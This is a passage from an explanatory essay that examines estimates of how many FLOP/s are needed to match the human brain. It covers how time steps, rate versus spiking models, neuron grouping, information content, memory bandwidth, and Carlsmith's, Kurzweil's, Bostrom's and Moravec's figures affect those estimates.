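Carlsmith concludes that $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s is probably enough for synapses, firing and learning together. The low end allows one FLOP per synaptic event and a simple neuron model. The high end allows 100 FLOPs per event, or a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron, which he thinks is more detail than the brain's abilities require.

His main reason is that simpler models have predicted neurons' spikes fairly well. In one test, a neuron model with two variables predicted 96 per cent of a detailed model's spikes to within 2 ms. Simple models have done less well with real excitatory neurons from the cortex, predicting about 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes. Many of these tests injected current directly into the soma, so they did not test whether the models could reproduce what dendrites do.

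He gives two further reasons. The first is that artificial neural networks perform complex tasks with very simple units, and replacing one nonlinear function with another often makes little difference. The second is that most other signals in the brain are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes. For instance, a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of certain hormone-like signalling molecules, so a program would seldom have to calculate their release. He thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

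The disagreement about spike timing fits easily within this range. With the Izhikevich model and one FLOP per spike delivery, shortening the step from 10 ms to 0.1 ms raises the total from $1.1\times10^{15}$ to $1.4\times10^{16}$ FLOP/s. To leave the range, an estimate would have to combine a short step with a neuron model that needs many FLOPs or update every synapse at every step.

### Two meanings of an estimate based on firing rates

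Low estimates of the brain's FLOP/s are sometimes described as "based on firing rates", which can mean either that they assume the brain uses firing rates to carry information or that they use the average firing rate to count synaptic events. Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ events per second is of the second kind, and it makes no assumption about how precisely the spikes are timed. A simulation that delivers one spike per second to each synapse needs the same number of additions whether it records the spike to the nearest 10 ms or the nearest microsecond.

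It can also mean that the simulated neurons send each other rates instead of spikes. Suppose a program updates every connection in such a network every 10 ms. At each update, it multiplies the sender's rate by the strength of the synapse and adds the result to the receiver's input, which takes 2 FLOPs. With $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, this comes to

$$(10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{15})\times100\times2 = 2\times10^{16}\ \text{to}\ 2\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

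The rate network has coarser timing than the spiking simulation but needs more arithmetic. If neurons fire once per second, each synapse takes one operation per second in the spiking simulation and 200 in the rate network. The rate network would need fewer operations only if the neurons fired more than 200 times per second or if the network updated its rates less than once every two seconds.

Carlsmith suggests that a rate model might need fewer than two FLOPs per spike, because a neuron has to fire several spikes to convey a rate. This is true only if the program updates the rate less often than the neuron fires. If a neuron fires once per second and the time step is 10 ms, the program updates the rate 100 times per spike.

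A rate model can also save a lot of computation by replacing many neurons with one variable. Suppose the brain has $10^{15}$ synapses and groups of 100 neurons always fire at the same rate. If each group still receives input from 10,000 groups, the number of connections falls a hundredfold and the required computation falls from $2\times10^{17}$ to $2\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If each group receives input from only 100 groups, the required computation falls to $2\times10^{13}$ FLOP/s.

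Carlsmith regards such grouping as one of the most promising ways to reach a lower estimate. He cites evidence that about ten variables can describe most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. The rate view can therefore justify a low estimate, but the reduction comes from simulating fewer variables and connections, not from a 10 ms step alone.

### Older estimates with a built-in clock

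Several older estimates include an implicit time step. In his 2005 estimate, Ray Kurzweil started from $10^{14}$ connections and assumed that each could act again after 5 ms. This gives about $10^{16}$ synaptic operations per second, as if every synapse were active 200 times per second. Kurzweil then allowed 1,000 calculations for each operation to cover the effects of dendrites, which gave $10^{19}$ calculations per second. With one spike per second at each synapse, the same allowance would give $10^{17}$ calculations per second.

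In 1998, Nick Bostrom estimated that the brain performs about $10^{17}$ operations per second, assuming that each synapse carries 100 signals per second. Updating every synapse every 10 ms would give the same count. Carlsmith considers 100 spikes per second far too high as an average, though some neurons can briefly fire that fast.

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed at different levels of detail. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons would take $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a network of spiking neurons $10^{18}$, a model of the cell's chemistry $10^{25}$, and a simulation of the random behaviour of single molecules $10^{43}$. In an informal poll at a workshop, participants tended to think that emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the chemical model. The attendees were probably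 not typical of neuroscientists.

Carlsmith notes that the figure for the spiking network seems inconsistent with the method behind their other figures. That method multiplies the number of simulated elements, the operations per element and the steps per second:

$$10^{15}\times10\times10^{3} = 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

which is ten times their figure. In either case, most of the total comes from updating every synapse every millisecond. If a program spent the same ten operations on a synapse only when a spike arrived, once per second, it would need $10^{16}$ FLOP/s for the synapses.

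Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the roadmap in 2025. They report feasibility studies in which large clusters of graphics processors used simplified neurons to run simulations approaching the size of the human brain. They recommend collecting complete data on small animals such as worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies to find out which details a model can leave out.

They also keep the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal processes at a chosen level of detail. Carlsmith estimates the compute needed to perform the same tasks as the brain, which in these terms requires only a simulation. That explains part of the gap between his range and the 2008 figures, because a simulation can skip any process that does not affect the result, and can use a time step coarser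 than the brain's temporal precision if performance does not suffer.

### Time steps in estimates based on vision

Another way to estimate the brain's FLOP/s is to start with a part of the visual system whose function a program can already imitate, then scale up. Hans Moravec did this with the retina. He allowed 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement in each of a million small patches of the image, ten times per second. This gives $10^9$ calculations per second for the retina, or $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ for the brain, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons, synapses or energy.

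Moravec's estimate uses a rate of ten times per second, or a time step of 100 ms. He chose this rate because people cannot tell separate images apart at higher speeds, but they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 times per second. Using 50 times per second would raise his estimate fivefold.

Later models predict the spikes of retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that one such model, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, needs about $10^7$ FLOP/s per cell, and that another, by Batty and colleagues, needs about $10^8$. The first uses 10 ms steps and the second 0.83 ms steps, so both need about 100,000 FLOPs per cell for each step. The tenfold difference in FLOP/s comes almost entirely from the time step, though the match in FLOPs per step is partly luck, because Carlsmith had to guess how many cells could share each network's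 calculations.

Moravec's estimate is 1,000 calculations per cell per second, a ten-thousandth as many as the model with 10 ms steps needs. His longer time step accounts for a factor of ten, and his simpler calculation accounts for the other factor of 1,000. Even in the retina, one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, the estimate depends more on the choice of what to reproduce than on the time step.

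### How much information finer timing adds

A tenfold finer time resolution adds little information to a spike train. Suppose a neuron fires at random at rate $F$, and someone records in every bin of width $\Delta$ whether it fired. The probability of a spike in a bin is $q = F\Delta$, and the record contains at most

$$\frac{-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)}{\Delta}$$

bits per second. At one spike per second, this is 11.4 bits per second with 1 ms bins and 14.7 with 0.1 ms bins. Each tenfold refinement adds about 3.3 bits per spike, because it takes 3.3 bits to specify which of ten smaller bins contains the spike.

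These figures are upper limits. If a neuron's spike times vary by 1 ms and that variation carries no information, most of the extra 3.3 bits describe noise.

A program that stored a 0 or a 1 for every bin would use 1,000 bits per second at 1 ms and 10,000 at 0.1 ms. Storing only the spike times takes close to the 11.4 or 14.7 bits per second given by the formula.

Christiano used a similar figure of about 10 bits per spike to estimate how much information moves around the brain. If $10^{11}$ neurons each fire once per second, the estimate is about $10^{11}$ bytes per second between nearby neurons. Christiano compared this with the V100, a processor common in AI work when Carlsmith wrote, which can move $10^{12}$ bytes per second to and from its memory and perform $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. If evolution balanced communication and computation about as well as engineers do, the brain might need no more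 than $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Recording spikes to 0.1 ms instead of 1 ms would raise the estimate of the brain's traffic by 29 per cent, which would hardly change the comparison.

Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight. Processing a small amount of information can take a large amount of computation. One of his examples is a number about 800 bits long that took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. A neuron probably doesn't do anything like this, but counting its input and output bits cannot rule out a complicated calculation in between.

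### Memory and the movement of data

Carlsmith assumes that a computer has all the memory it needs and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, which is often not true of real machines.

At one byte per synapse, the brain's synaptic strengths would fill $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ bytes. A V100 holds $3\times10^{10}$ bytes, so storing the strengths would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. A shorter time step does not change this number, but it can change how often the program has to read the strengths from memory.

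Suppose 30,000 V100s hold $10^{15}$ synapses, each of which receives one spike per second. Together, the processors can perform $3\times10^{18}$ FLOP/s and read $3\times10^{16}$ bytes per second from memory. If the program reads one byte per synapse only when a spike arrives, it reads $10^{15}$ bytes per second, about 3 per cent of the available memory bandwidth. If it reads every synapse every millisecond, it needs $10^{18}$ bytes per second, more than 30 times the available bandwidth. At one FLOP per update, it would need only $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, which the processors can perform. An estimate based on FLOP/s alone would therefore wrongly suggest that this simulation could run in real time.

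A shortage of memory can also add arithmetic. Izhikevich could not store the synaptic strengths of his largest brain simulation, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the network's connections at every time step. With this method, making the step ten times shorter means regenerating the connections ten times as often.

### Why a sufficient budget is not a minimum

A working simulation shows that its FLOP/s are enough, but a different program might do the same tasks with far fewer. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by examining an old one. The old bridge can show that a certain number is enough, but a better design might need fewer.

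He also tries counting parts and time steps on a computer chip. A V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP/s. It performs about $10^{14}$, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Every tick matters to the chip's operation, but most of what the transistors do at each tick is a small part of a larger calculation.

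Estimates that count every synapse at every millisecond could be too high for the same reason. Estimates could also be too low, because someone who understands neither chips nor brains may leave out an essential part. Christiano expects that the brain performs at least some tasks nearly optimally and uses most of its resources for them. For those tasks, an accurate count of the brain's operations would be close to the minimum needed, but nobody has yet identified such a task and measured what it requires.
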